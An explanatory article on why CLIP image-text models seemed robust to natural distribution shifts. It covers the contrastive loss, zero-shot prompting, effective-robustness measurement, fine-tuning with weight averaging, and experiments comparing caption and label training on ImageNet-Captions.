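# Why image-text models such as CLIP appeared robust: training data, language supervision and the contrastive loss

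## How CLIP classifies images and how its robustness is measured

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. For most of the 2010s, researchers trained and compared classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose standard version has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. These classifiers became very accurate on ImageNet's own test images. But when the test pictures came from another source, or showed the objects from odd angles or as drawings, accuracy often fell by ten percentage points or far more, even where people had little trouble.

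In 2021 the research company OpenAI released CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), a set of models trained on 400 million web images and their accompanying text. These models lost far less accuracy than earlier classifiers on the same altered tests. The reason was unclear because OpenAI had changed the data, the form of supervision, the training objective and the way of classifying all at once. Later experiments have mostly traced the gain to the training images, though some results conflict with this explanation. CLIP refers both to the training method and to OpenAI's 2021 models, and other groups have since applied the method to their own data.

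### Two encoders and a matching task

A CLIP model has two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the text encoder does the same for text. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) tried two standard designs for the image encoder, ResNets and Vision Transformers, and used a Transformer, the design behind modern language models, for the text encoder. A final projection puts both embeddings into one shared space, where the model compares them using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

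Training runs on batches of N image-text pairs; OpenAI used batches of 32,768. The model compares every image in the batch with every text, which gives a table of N × N similarities. The N entries on the diagonal belong to the true pairs and all the others to mismatches. Write Sᵢⱼ for the cosine similarity of image i and text j, multiplied by a scale factor that the model learns during training and that OpenAI capped at 100. The contrastive loss, which training tries to make small, is

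L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(Sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Sᵢⱼ) ) + log( exp(Sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼᵢ) ) ]

The left-hand fraction is the probability the model assigns to the matching text for image i, out of all N texts in the batch. The right-hand fraction is the probability it assigns to the matching image for text i, out of all N images. The loss is called symmetric because it averages the two directions.

OpenAI chose this loss for speed. Radford and colleagues first trained a model to write out each image's caption, and it learned to recognise ImageNet classes three times more slowly than a simple baseline that predicted only which words the caption contained. Replacing word prediction with the matching task made learning another four times more efficient.

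### Zero-shot classification

An ordinary classifier ends in a layer with one set of weights per class, learned from labelled examples. A CLIP model can classify images without these examples, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes each class name into a short text, the text encoder embeds the texts, and the model picks the text whose embedding is most similar to the image's embedding.

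Suppose CLIP is used to classify a photograph of a boxer dog in a pet data set with three classes: boxer, beagle and Persian cat. The word "boxer" alone is ambiguous because it can also mean an athlete, so Radford and colleagues put pet names into the template "A photo of a {label}, a type of pet." If the photograph's similarities to the three texts are 0.28, 0.24 and 0.20 (invented figures), multiplying them by a scale factor of 100 gives 28, 24 and 20. Taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the three exponentials gives probabilities of about 98.2%, 1.8% and 0.03%, so CLIP predicts "boxer".

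Training uses the same calculation. If those three texts were the captions in a batch of three, the photograph would add −log 0.982, or about 0.02, to the image-to-text half of the loss (before averaging). If the beagle caption had scored 0.28 and the boxer caption 0.24, the photograph would have added about 4. Radford and colleagues therefore describe each training step as a randomly generated classification problem with 32,768 classes and one example of each.

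The wording of the template affects accuracy. On ImageNet, the template "A photo of a {label}." gained 1.3 points over bare class names, and averaging the text embeddings from 80 different templates gained another 3.5. With this averaging, OpenAI's best CLIP model reached 76.2% on ImageNet without training on its labelled images. The original ResNet-50, a classifier trained on all 1.28 million of them, had the same accuracy, so the two models could be compared directly on other tests.

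### The five shifted test sets

Researchers distinguish natural distribution shifts, which come from how real pictures were made or collected, from synthetic shifts, which come from editing existing images, for example by adding noise or blur. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that robustness to synthetic shifts was at best a weak guide to robustness to natural ones. Work on CLIP repeatedly uses five test sets with natural shifts.

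ImageNetV2 is the closest to the original. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated ImageNet's construction: they took photographs uploaded to Flickr in a similar period and paid online workers to pick out those that matched each class. On the resulting 10,000 images, models spanning a decade of research lost 11 to 14 points of accuracy. The newest models lost slightly less than older ones, whereas they should have lost the most if the field had tuned its models to the old test set. The selection step seems a more likely cause. When Recht and colleagues kept only the images that workers had chosen most often, average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original. On the standard version, which they tried to match to the original's selection rates, it was nearly 12 points lower. Both versions have correct labels and draw on the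 same pool. The size of the drop is open to dispute. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that the drop shrinks to 3.6 points after correction for statistical biases in how the set was built.

The same paper introduced ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, embroidery, toys, tattoos and origami. ImageNet deliberately excluded such images by instructing its annotators to collect only photographs. A ResNet-50 correctly classified 92.1% of the ordinary images in those 200 classes and 36.1% of the renditions.

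ImageNet-Sketch removes colour as well. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) built it in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* by searching Google Images for "sketch of" followed by each of the 1,000 class names, restricting the results to black and white, and deleting wrong matches by hand. Each class has 50 images, including flipped or rotated copies where the search found too few.

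*ObjectNet*, by Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, contains images of real objects with randomised backgrounds, rotations and camera viewpoints, so that a model cannot rely on cues such as the kitchen counter usually found behind a kettle. It shares 113 classes with ImageNet. Object detectors showed a 40–45% drop in performance on *ObjectNet* relative to other benchmarks.

ImageNet-A is unusual because Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) chose its images for their difficulty to a particular model. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, they downloaded labelled pictures from several websites and discarded any that either of two ResNet-50 classifiers got right, along with any where the correct class received more than 15% confidence. This step reduced the dragonfly images from 81,413 to 8,925, and further thinning and selection by hand left 80. The full set has 7,500 images in 200 classes. They estimate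 that people classify about 90% of the images correctly, while a DenseNet-121, which was not used in the filtering, was right on around 2%.

### Effective robustness

A model's accuracy on a shifted test set reflects both its robustness and its general accuracy, since a better model usually does better on every test. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second model scores one point higher on the shifted test, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first. Comparing the drops doesn't separate robustness from general accuracy either, because on ImageNetV2 the drop tends to shrink as ImageNet accuracy rises.

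What helps is a regularity that Recht and colleagues noticed: if each model is a point, with ImageNet accuracy across and shifted accuracy up, the points fall almost exactly on a line. On ImageNetV2 the fit is roughly 1.11 × ImageNet accuracy − 20.2 points. Taori and colleagues turned this trend line into a baseline and measured each model's height above it:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁(f) is the accuracy of model f on ImageNet, acc₂(f) is its accuracy on the shifted test set, and β(x) is the shifted accuracy of ordinary ImageNet models whose ImageNet accuracy is x. They fitted β to 78 models with no special robustness training. For test sets with fewer classes, they computed acc₁ on only the matching ImageNet classes. ρ is the model's effective robustness, which is about zero for an ordinary model.

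Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) report in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* that a model trained on ImageNet with 75% accuracy there usually drops 12 points on ImageNetV2, so β(75%) is 63% (the line above gives 63.05). An OpenAI CLIP model with the same ImageNet accuracy drops only 6 points, to 69%. Its effective robustness is therefore 69 − 63 = 6 points, half the usual drop. In the best case Taori and colleagues reported before CLIP, training on vastly more data cut the ImageNetV2 drop from 8.6 points to 7.5.

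A high ρ does not guarantee high accuracy. Taori and colleagues found that models trained to resist deliberately perturbed images had an average ρ of 6.7 points on a test of consistency across video frames, but were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the difficult frames than the same models without that training. Effective robustness also depends on the peculiarities of ImageNet, which serves as the reference, and later work has questioned that choice.

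### Why the axes are stretched

Accuracy must lie between 0% and 100%, but a straight line can go beyond those limits. The ImageNetV2 fit above would predict a negative accuracy for any model that scores under about 18% on ImageNet. Researchers therefore plot each accuracy p after a transformation that spreads the interval from 0 to 1 over the whole number line. The logit is log(p/(1 − p)), and the probit is Φ⁻¹(p), the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. Both stretch the ends of the interval. On the logit scale, the step from 98% to 99%, which halves the errors, is more than 17 times as long as the step from 50% to 51%. The trend lines also fit better on these scales. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reports an R² of 0.996 for ImageNet against ImageNetV2 on the probit scale across 219 models, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Researchers fit β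 on the transformed scale but express ρ in ordinary percentage points.

Recht and colleagues offer a small model of why a line should appear at all. Give every image a difficulty τ and every classifier a skill s, and let the chance of a correct answer be Φ(s − τ). If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the classifier's accuracy works out as

Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

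The probit is the inverse of Φ, so transformed accuracy is a linear function of skill on every test set. Transformed accuracy on one test set is therefore also a linear function of transformed accuracy on another, with a slope that depends on the two variances and an intercept that depends on the difference in mean difficulty. More skill moves a classifier up the line. A classifier would leave the line only if the images that are hard for it differed from those that are hard for other classifiers. Recht and colleagues warn against taking this model as the true explanation, but it is useful for understanding what a positive ρ means.

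### Training set size drops out

OpenAI trained its CLIP models on about 300 times as many images as ImageNet contains, but experiments with smaller training sets suggest that quantity alone does not explain their robustness. Taori and colleagues trained models on random subsets of ImageNet, reduced by factors of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. Accuracy fell on both ImageNet and ImageNetV2, but the models stayed on the trend line. Cutting the number of classes to 500, 250 or 125 did not change effective robustness either. Miller and colleagues got the same result on CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark with ten classes, using random subsets of 1% to 80% of the training set. Changing the length of training or the size of the model also moved models along the line.

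A random thirty-second of ImageNet has the same mixture of viewpoints and styles as the full dataset, and both contain almost no drawings. A model trained on the subset learns less, but from the same kinds of images. Miller and colleagues analyze a mathematical version in which two classes are clouds of points and the shift moves the clouds in a random direction. Any linear classifier with no information about that direction lands very close to a single line on the probit scale. Training data from another source may carry such information, and a model trained on it can end up above the line. In their experiments, starting from an ImageNet model changed the trend for wildlife photographs from camera traps but not for satellite images.

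Taori and colleagues cautioned that all their subsets were smaller than ImageNet, and that extra data might begin to help only once accuracy on the original test is nearly saturated. One of their larger cases is evidence against this. A ResNet-101 trained on JFT-300M, Google's internal collection of 300 million images, had an effective robustness of −0.23 points, despite training on nearly as many images as OpenAI used for CLIP. Fang and colleagues treat size as ruled out as the explanation for CLIP's robustness, which seems fair, though size still matters a great deal for a CLIP model's accuracy on ImageNet itself.

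The linear trend does not hold on every test set. On ImageNet-A, models weaker than a ResNet-50 score close to chance, and above that level each extra percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A, so Fang and colleagues leave the set out of some of their plots. Miller and colleagues found no linear trend on tumour images from different hospitals, where models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50% to 95% on a new one. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can even make accuracy on familiar and new data move in opposite directions. The trend is reliable enough to use on the other four ImageNet-based sets.

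Architecture is not a promising explanation either, since Radford and colleagues had already found that it did not affect the robustness of their CLIP models. Fang and colleagues were left with four differences between those models and an ordinary ImageNet classifier. The first is the training distribution: OpenAI collected image-text pairs whose text contained any of 500,000 search terms, and did not require the images to be photographs. The second is language supervision, which replaces class labels with free text during training. The third is the use of language at test time, when prompts supply the weights that a conventional classifier learns from examples. The fourth is the contrastive loss, which trains the model to match each image to its text among the others in the batch, whereas standard training scores every image against the same 1,000 classes. The effects of these differences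 are hard to separate because captions also made such a broad collection affordable, since nobody had to label 400 million images by hand.

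## OpenAI's 2021 result and how it fades when CLIP is trained on ImageNet

Earlier studies often blamed deep learning itself for failures on shifted test sets, because networks learn patterns that hold throughout their training data but break elsewhere. Radford and colleagues noted that most of this evidence came from models trained on ImageNet, so the cause could be ImageNet, deep learning, or some combination of the two. They used zero-shot CLIP, which had not been trained on ImageNet's labels, to check.

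### Zero-shot CLIP against a ResNet-101

OpenAI used seven natural shifts from Taori and colleagues' study: ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and two sets of video frames, YouTube-BB and ImageNet-Vid. A ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet made five times as many mistakes on these sets as on ImageNet's validation images. OpenAI's best CLIP model, ViT-L/14@336px (a large Vision Transformer that takes 336-pixel-wide images), has the same ImageNet accuracy as this ResNet-101, so the two can be compared directly. The table gives their accuracies in per cent.

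| Test set | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.2 | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3 | 70.1 | +5.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7 | 88.9 | +51.2 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6 | 72.3 | +39.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2 | 60.2 | +35.0 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7 | 77.1 | +74.4 |

The 74-point difference on ImageNet-A overstates CLIP's advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues kept only pictures that ResNet-50 models got wrong, which also puts ResNet-101, a deeper network of the same design, at a disadvantage that CLIP doesn't share. The other sets don't have this bias against ResNets. On ImageNet-Sketch, accuracy is 51 points lower than on ImageNet for ResNet-101 and 16 points lower for CLIP. On ImageNetV2, the drops are 11.9 and 6.1 points. Across all seven sets and all their CLIP models, Radford and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet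 and accuracy on the shifted sets by up to 75%.

Some of the advantage comes from naming the classes well. YouTube-BB and ImageNet-Vid use broad categories, such as "person", for which ImageNet has no single class. Taori and colleagues took the highest score among the related ImageNet classes, which for "person" were baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver. With CLIP, the user can write "person" into the prompt. Classifiers built from each test set's own class names raised average effective robustness by 5 points, but all of the gain came from YouTube-BB (26.9 points), ImageNet-Vid (8.3) and ObjectNet (2.3, already included in its 72.3% in the table). The other four sets did not change, so better naming can't explain the results on sketches and renditions.

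### Fitting a classifier to ImageNet

Radford and colleagues then froze CLIP's image encoder and fitted a logistic regression to its features, using the labelled ImageNet training images. In this method, called a linear probe, only the class weights are new. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, which equalled the best result of 2018. They estimated that the gain corresponded to roughly three years of progress in the field.

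Almost none of this gain carried over to the seven other test sets. Accuracy rose by 5.8 points on ImageNetV2 and 0.6 on YouTube-BB, but fell by 4.7 on ImageNet-R, 3.8 on ObjectNet, 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch, 1.9 on ImageNet-A and 0.5 on ImageNet-Vid. On average, it fell by about one point.

ImageNetV2 looks like an exception, but effective robustness fell there too. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, fitted this trend line to ordinary ImageNet models:

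logit(ImageNetV2 accuracy) = 0.9225 × logit(ImageNet accuracy) − 0.4896

Zero-shot CLIP scored 76.2% on ImageNet and 70.1% on ImageNetV2. The line predicts 64.2% on ImageNetV2 for an ordinary model with the same ImageNet accuracy, so CLIP's effective robustness was 5.9 points. The probe scored 85.4% on ImageNet and 75.9% on ImageNetV2, where the line predicts 75.8%. The probe was more accurate than zero-shot CLIP on ImageNetV2, but its effective robustness was only 0.1 points.

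Radford and colleagues repeated the fit with 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 labelled images per class. With few images, the classifiers were still more robust than existing ImageNet models. This advantage shrank as the number of images grew and was mostly, though not entirely, gone with the full training set.

The classifier fitted on 16 images per class has the same ImageNet accuracy as zero-shot CLIP and uses the same image features, yet it is notably less robust. Higher ImageNet accuracy therefore can't explain its loss of robustness. The difference is that zero-shot CLIP gets its class weights from text, while the fitted classifier gets them from 16,000 ImageNet photographs.

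### The "cheating" explanation and its limits

*CLIP*, OpenAI's announcement of the models, presents this experiment as a test of a "cheating hypothesis". The hypothesis is that ordinary models optimise for the benchmark, like a student who prepares for an exam by studying only past papers, and so score better on it than their real ability warrants. On this view, zero-shot CLIP's ImageNet score is a fairer guide to its performance elsewhere because the model was not trained on ImageNet. When OpenAI did train CLIP on ImageNet, its score there rose by almost 10 points, but its average on the other seven sets did not improve.

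The experiment supports a narrower claim, that labelled ImageNet images teach a classifier things that help mainly on ImageNet. It is weaker evidence that training on those images explains why ordinary models do so badly under distribution shift. The adapted CLIP model and the ResNet-101 were both trained on ImageNet labels, but the adapted CLIP model gets 84.2% on ImageNet-R and the ResNet-101 gets 37.7%. Their 9-point difference on ImageNet seems too small to account for that gap. Some benefit of CLIP's pretraining remains after the probe is fitted, even though the average effective robustness nearly vanishes.

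Radford and colleagues reasoned that a zero-shot model shouldn't be able to exploit a spurious correlation that holds only in ImageNet, because it never trained on ImageNet. But they cautioned that it can still exploit correlations that its pretraining data share with the test data. For example, if kettles tend to appear on kitchen counters in both web photographs and ImageNet, CLIP can learn to rely on the counter without training on ImageNet.

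They also wrote that the size and diversity of the pretraining data, or the language supervision, could make models robust whether or not they were fine-tuned. They asked whether the 9.2 points came mainly from spurious correlations, whether the effect was specific to CLIP, ImageNet and these shifts, and whether it would also appear when the whole network was fine-tuned. They had no confident answers.

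Fitting the probe lowers effective robustness even though CLIP's 400 million pretraining images, their captions, the contrastive loss and the image encoder stay the same. The pretraining data alone therefore do not determine how robust the final classifier is, and the data it learns from last also matter. But the probe both adds ImageNet images and removes the text from the classifier. Separating these two effects requires either experiments on the prompts themselves or a model trained without text.

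### The same fading in models without text

Andreassen and colleagues at Google tested a Big Transfer (BiT) model, a ResNet trained on Google's JFT images with class labels and no captions. To get ImageNet predictions without any ImageNet training, they used a hand-built map to match JFT's classes to similar ImageNet classes. The model's ImageNet accuracy was about 5 points below CLIP's, but its effective robustness was the same. They took this to suggest that zero-shot use accounts for much of CLIP's robustness. It also means that a model can match CLIP's effective robustness without captions or a loss that matches images to text, though they made this comparison only on ImageNetV2, the mildest of the shifts.

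They then fine-tuned pretrained models on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, and measured effective robustness after every pass through the training data. For models pretrained on large, varied data, effective robustness rose, peaked partway through and then declined, while accuracy on the standard and shifted test sets was still climbing. Models that started from random weights stayed close to the trend line. By the end of ImageNet training, the pretrained models had no effective robustness left on ImageNetV2 but kept some on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. This fits the result for the CLIP probe, which also kept much of its accuracy on renditions.

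This may explain why Taori and colleagues found no effective robustness in a ResNet-101 trained on JFT. Radford and colleagues pointed out that researchers commonly study and release such models only after fine-tuning them on ImageNet. If this ResNet-101 was also fine-tuned, it may have been robust beforehand, and its score of −0.23 is poor evidence about the value of its pretraining data.

Andreassen and colleagues compared two BiT models that were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes, and later trained on CIFAR-10. One was also trained on the standard 1,000-class ImageNet in between. This extra step lowered peak effective robustness on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected CIFAR-10 test set, by about 1 point. Peak robustness also rose with the number of JFT images in pretraining, then levelled off. The researchers suspect this was because they had kept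 the number of training steps fixed.

Simple forgetting does not seem to explain why effective robustness fades, although networks do tend to lose an old task when they train on a new one. The ImageNet accuracy of a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet fell from 69% to 39% by the time the model reached 92% on CIFAR-10. Mixing ImageNet images into the CIFAR-10 training kept ImageNet accuracy at 63% but preserved no more effective robustness. Two other methods, training with the old set of classes and varying the difficulty of the examples over time, also failed to combine high accuracy with high effective robustness. CLIP's linear probe is further evidence against simple forgetting, because its encoder is frozen and cannot forget anything.

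The robust models make different errors from the ordinary ones. Of the ImageNet test images, 4.8% were misclassified by every ordinary model in the comparison. The most accurate BiT model with effective robustness got 10% of these right, 237 images in 198 classes, and zero-shot CLIP got about 8%. The researchers looked through all 237 and saw no pattern. Recht and colleagues' explanation of the trend line assumes that the same images are hard for all models, which is not true of these models. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, both models' errors became more like those of the ordinary models, though CLIP's remained somewhat distinct.

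### Averaging the weights

If a fine-tuned model and its zero-shot parent are good at different things, it makes sense to combine them. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, did this by averaging their weights, a method they call WiSE-FT. With θ₀ for the zero-shot weights and θ₁ for the weights after ordinary fine-tuning, the combined model uses

θ = (1 − α) θ₀ + α θ₁

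where α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 0.5 each weight moves halfway back to its value before ImageNet training. The result is a single network, so it costs no more to run than either parent.

The table shows their results, in per cent, for the same CLIP model, ViT-L/14@336px. Their zero-shot figures differ slightly from OpenAI's because they re-ran the model in their own code. End-to-end fine-tuning adjusts the whole image encoder as well as the class weights.

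| Model | ImageNet | Average of five shifts | V2 | Sketch | R | ObjectNet | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 73.4 | 70.5 | 60.9 | 89.0 | 69.1 | 77.7 |
| Linear classifier | 85.2 | 72.6 | 75.8 | 58.7 | 85.3 | 67.2 | 76.1 |
| End-to-end | 86.2 | 68.6 | 76.8 | 57.9 | 79.8 | 63.3 | 65.4 |
| Linear, α = 0.5 | 83.7 | 75.9 | 76.3 | 63.0 | 89.6 | 70.7 | 79.7 |
| End-to-end, α = 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 | 79.5 | 64.7 | 89.4 | 71.1 | 79.9 |

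End-to-end fine-tuning harms robustness more than training a linear classifier does, which answers one of Radford and colleagues' questions. It gains one more point on ImageNet than the linear classifier but scores 12 points below zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet-A. Averaging the weights of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models produces a model that beats the zero-shot model on all five shifted sets and the fine-tuned model on ImageNet. Wortsman and colleagues report slightly higher figures for an "optimal" α, but they chose that value using the test results, so α = 0.5 is the fairer measure.

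WiSE-FT improves accuracy more than effective robustness. On ImageNetV2, zero-shot CLIP is about 5.8 points above the trend line, the end-to-end fine-tuned model is on the line, and the WiSE-FT model is about 1.8 points above it. WiSE-FT recovers roughly a third of the effective robustness that fine-tuning removed.

For the linear classifier, averaging the weights gives exactly the same result as averaging the two models' output scores, which makes it fairly clear why averaging works. Wortsman and colleagues measured each model's confidence as the difference between its highest and second-highest class scores. The zero-shot model was more confident on shifted images and the fitted classifier was more confident on ImageNet images, so the average tends to follow the more reliable model when the two disagree. The exception was ImageNetV2, which closely copies ImageNet, where the average did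 not follow the zero-shot model more often.

This argument doesn't extend to the whole network, whose layers are nonlinear. Averaging the weights of two networks trained from separate random starts usually gives accuracy no better than chance. Averaging probably works here because fine-tuning begins at the zero-shot weights and stays close enough to them that accuracy remains high along the straight path between the two models. Wortsman and colleagues leave the exact reason open.

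Averaging also makes fine-tuning less risky. With a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/16, Wortsman and colleagues found two learning rates that gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart but accuracies under distribution shift up to 8 points apart. Nobody could have told from the ImageNet scores alone which model was more robust. Andreassen and colleagues had found that the learning rate made little difference, but they were studying whether effective robustness appears and then fades during training. Their finding doesn't settle how much accuracy a finished model keeps under shift.

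Models pretrained on labels alone also lose robustness when fine-tuned, and averaging restores part of it. For a Vision Transformer pretrained on JFT, with a class map in place of text prompts, averaging at α = 0.8 raised accuracy on the shifted sets by 2.2 points over the fine-tuned model and changed ImageNet accuracy by no more than 0.2 points.

### Fine-tuning methods since then

Researchers still use WiSE-FT as a baseline. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) compares methods on the smaller ViT-B/16 model and averages accuracy over three shifted datasets, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R. Zero-shot CLIP scored 68.35% on ImageNet and 62.60% on this average. Standard fine-tuning raised ImageNet accuracy to 81.30% but lowered the shifted average to 60.43%, while WiSE-FT raised both, to 82.50% and 66.60%. Two other robust fine-tuning methods, FLYP and TPGM, had slightly higher ImageNet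 accuracy than WiSE-FT but lower shifted averages, at 64.67% and 65.50%.

In the smaller model, WiSE-FT recovered only part of the robustness lost in fine-tuning. It scored 75.1% on ImageNet-R, against 77.6% for zero-shot CLIP, and 47.6% on ImageNet-A, against 50.1%. FLYP and TPGM also scored below zero-shot CLIP on both sets. Measured against the ImageNetV2 trend line, effective robustness was about 6.4 points for the zero-shot model, 0.2 after standard fine-tuning and 1.2 with WiSE-FT, a pattern similar to the larger model's.

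Another approach limits how far fine-tuning can move CLIP's image representations. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) does this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features drawn from a large set. The method, SAE-FT, keeps that set fixed during fine-tuning. On ViT-B/16 it reached 82.9% on ImageNet, the second-highest accuracy among the methods compared, and had the highest average accuracy on the shifted test sets.

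The researchers then paired the encoders they had fine-tuned on ImageNet with CLIP's original text classifier and tested them on other data sets without further training. SAE-FT again had the highest average accuracy. Standard fine-tuning did worse, which means that it damages the image features as well as the class weights that come from ImageNet's labels.

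## ImageNet-Captions: the same images trained with labels or with captions

Fang and colleagues trained models from scratch on the same photographs, some with captions and some with class labels, to separate the effect of ImageNet's photographs from the effect of removing the text. If language supervision itself makes a model robust, the caption models should be above the trend line and the label models on it.

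The experiment needed images with both labels and captions. ImageNet had labels but no captions, and the public collections of captioned web images lacked reliable labels. Captions written by a program would not resemble the text that CLIP trains on, so ImageNet-Captions uses the words that people originally posted with ImageNet's photographs.

### Recovering the original text

Much of ImageNet came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, where people can give their pictures a title, a description and tags. The standard 2012 release doesn't include this text. But a larger release from autumn 2011 listed a web address for each of its 14,197,122 images, and Flickr's API can return a photo's text from its identifier.

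Fang and colleagues kept only the Flickr addresses that belonged to the 1,000 standard classes, which left 642,147 images covering every class except "teddy bear". They then used duplicate-detection software to discard images that were not in the 2012 training set. They also removed 14,322 images with profane or offensive text, about 3% of the data. Most of these contained an expression from a ready-made list of 835. Eighteen entries on the list, such as "organ" and "screw", could also refer innocently to ImageNet classes, so people read the captions containing them and removed only 114. The final set has 463,622 images, a little over a third of the ImageNet training set.

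The median caption has 17 words, and about 90% of captions are mainly in English. The class name appears in the title for 51.6% of the images, in the description for 28.9%, in the tags for 73.8%, and in at least one of the three for 93.8%. Even so, the text often doesn't match the label closely. A picture in the class "payphone" has the title "A Phone Call at Night", a description of more than 170 words, and tags that include "telephone" and "blackandwhite". A picture in the class "drake" has the title "Reflected Duck" and no description.

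A CLIP model trained on captions made from titles alone reached 26.2% accuracy on ImageNet. Adding descriptions raised this to 27.8%, and adding tags as well raised it to 31.5%. Keeping only English captions, as OpenAI had done, cut the set to 367,000 images and lowered accuracy to 26.5%. Training on a random 80% of the set, about the same number of images, gave 27.1%, so the English filter did no better than removing images at random.

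### Training on captions and on labels

In every main run, Fang and colleagues trained the ResNet-50 image encoder from OpenAI's CLIP from random weights. For the caption models, they trained the encoder together with a text encoder for 32 epochs (passes through the data), using the contrastive loss and batches of 1,024 pairs. For the label models, they added a linear layer to the same image encoder and trained for 90 epochs with cross-entropy, the standard classification loss. They repeated both kinds of training on class-balanced subsets to get models of different accuracy. The table gives the results in per cent.

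| Training | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | ObjectNet | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, 30% of images | 10.8 | 8.6 | 4.7 | 0.8 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| Captions, 40% | 14.7 | 11.2 | 5.8 | 1.0 | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| Captions, 50% | 18.9 | 14.2 | 7.4 | 1.2 | 5.7 | 2.2 |
| Captions, 60% | 23.0 | 17.6 | 8.0 | 1.6 | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| Captions, 70% | 24.9 | 19.2 | 8.9 | 1.9 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| Captions, 80% | 27.1 | 21.4 | 9.0 | 2.2 | 7.8 | 2.8 |
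| Captions, 100% | 31.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 | 3.0 |
| Labels, 10% of images | 12.9 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Labels, 20% | 22.8 | 18.4 | 8.3 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| Labels, 30% | 29.3 | 23.1 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Labels, 40% | 33.8 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 | 2.8 |
| Labels, 60% | 41.2 | 33.0 | 16.7 | 7.2 | 11.2 | 2.9 |
| Labels, 80% | 46.1 | 37.4 | 19.2 | 9.1 | 13.4 | 3.7 |
| Labels, 100% | 48.7 | 40.0 | 21.6 | 10.8 | 15.8 | 3.8 |

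Training on these images is much more data-efficient with labels than with captions. When both models are trained on all the images, the label model is 17 points more accurate on ImageNet than the caption model, and it would need only about a third of the images to match the caption model. It is also more accurate on all five shifted test sets, as expected from its higher ImageNet accuracy.

### The comparison at equal accuracy

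Robustness should be compared between models with the same ImageNet accuracy. The full caption model scores 31.5% on ImageNet, which is 49% of the way between the label models trained on 30% and 40% of the images, which score 29.3% and 33.8%. Those label models score 3.6% and 4.7% on ImageNet-Sketch, so by linear interpolation a label model with 31.5% on ImageNet should score about 3.6 + 0.49 × 1.1 = 4.1%. The caption model scores 2.7%.

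The next table does the same for the other test sets. It also includes a pair that needs no interpolation, because the caption model trained on 60% of the images and the label model trained on 20% have nearly equal ImageNet accuracy.

| Model | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, 100% of images | 31.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Labels, interpolated | 31.5 | 25.3 | 11.9 | 4.1 | 6.9 |
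| Captions, 60% of images | 23.0 | 17.6 | 8.0 | 1.6 | 6.6 |
| Labels, 20% of images | 22.8 | 18.4 | 8.3 | 2.2 | 4.4 |

In both pairs, the caption model is slightly worse than the label model on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, and about 2 points better on ObjectNet. For the first pair, the average over these four sets is 11.7% with captions and 12.1% with labels. The caption model also scores higher on ImageNet-A, 3.0% against about 2.6%, but models this weak get almost everything wrong there, so the difference means little.

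The ObjectNet advantage is small compared with the 40 points by which OpenAI's best model beat a ResNet-101 on that set. It is also no larger than the effect of incidental choices such as the network and the number of training images. Fang and colleagues trained a smaller network, a ResNet-18, on the full set with labels, and it reached 40.5% on ImageNet, close to the 41.2% of the ResNet-50 trained on 60% of the images. But the ResNet-18 scored 2.4 points higher on ImageNet-R and 1.7 points higher on ObjectNet, and neither model was trained on captions. Fang and colleagues conclude that the caption models follow roughly the same trend as the label models, and the results support this.

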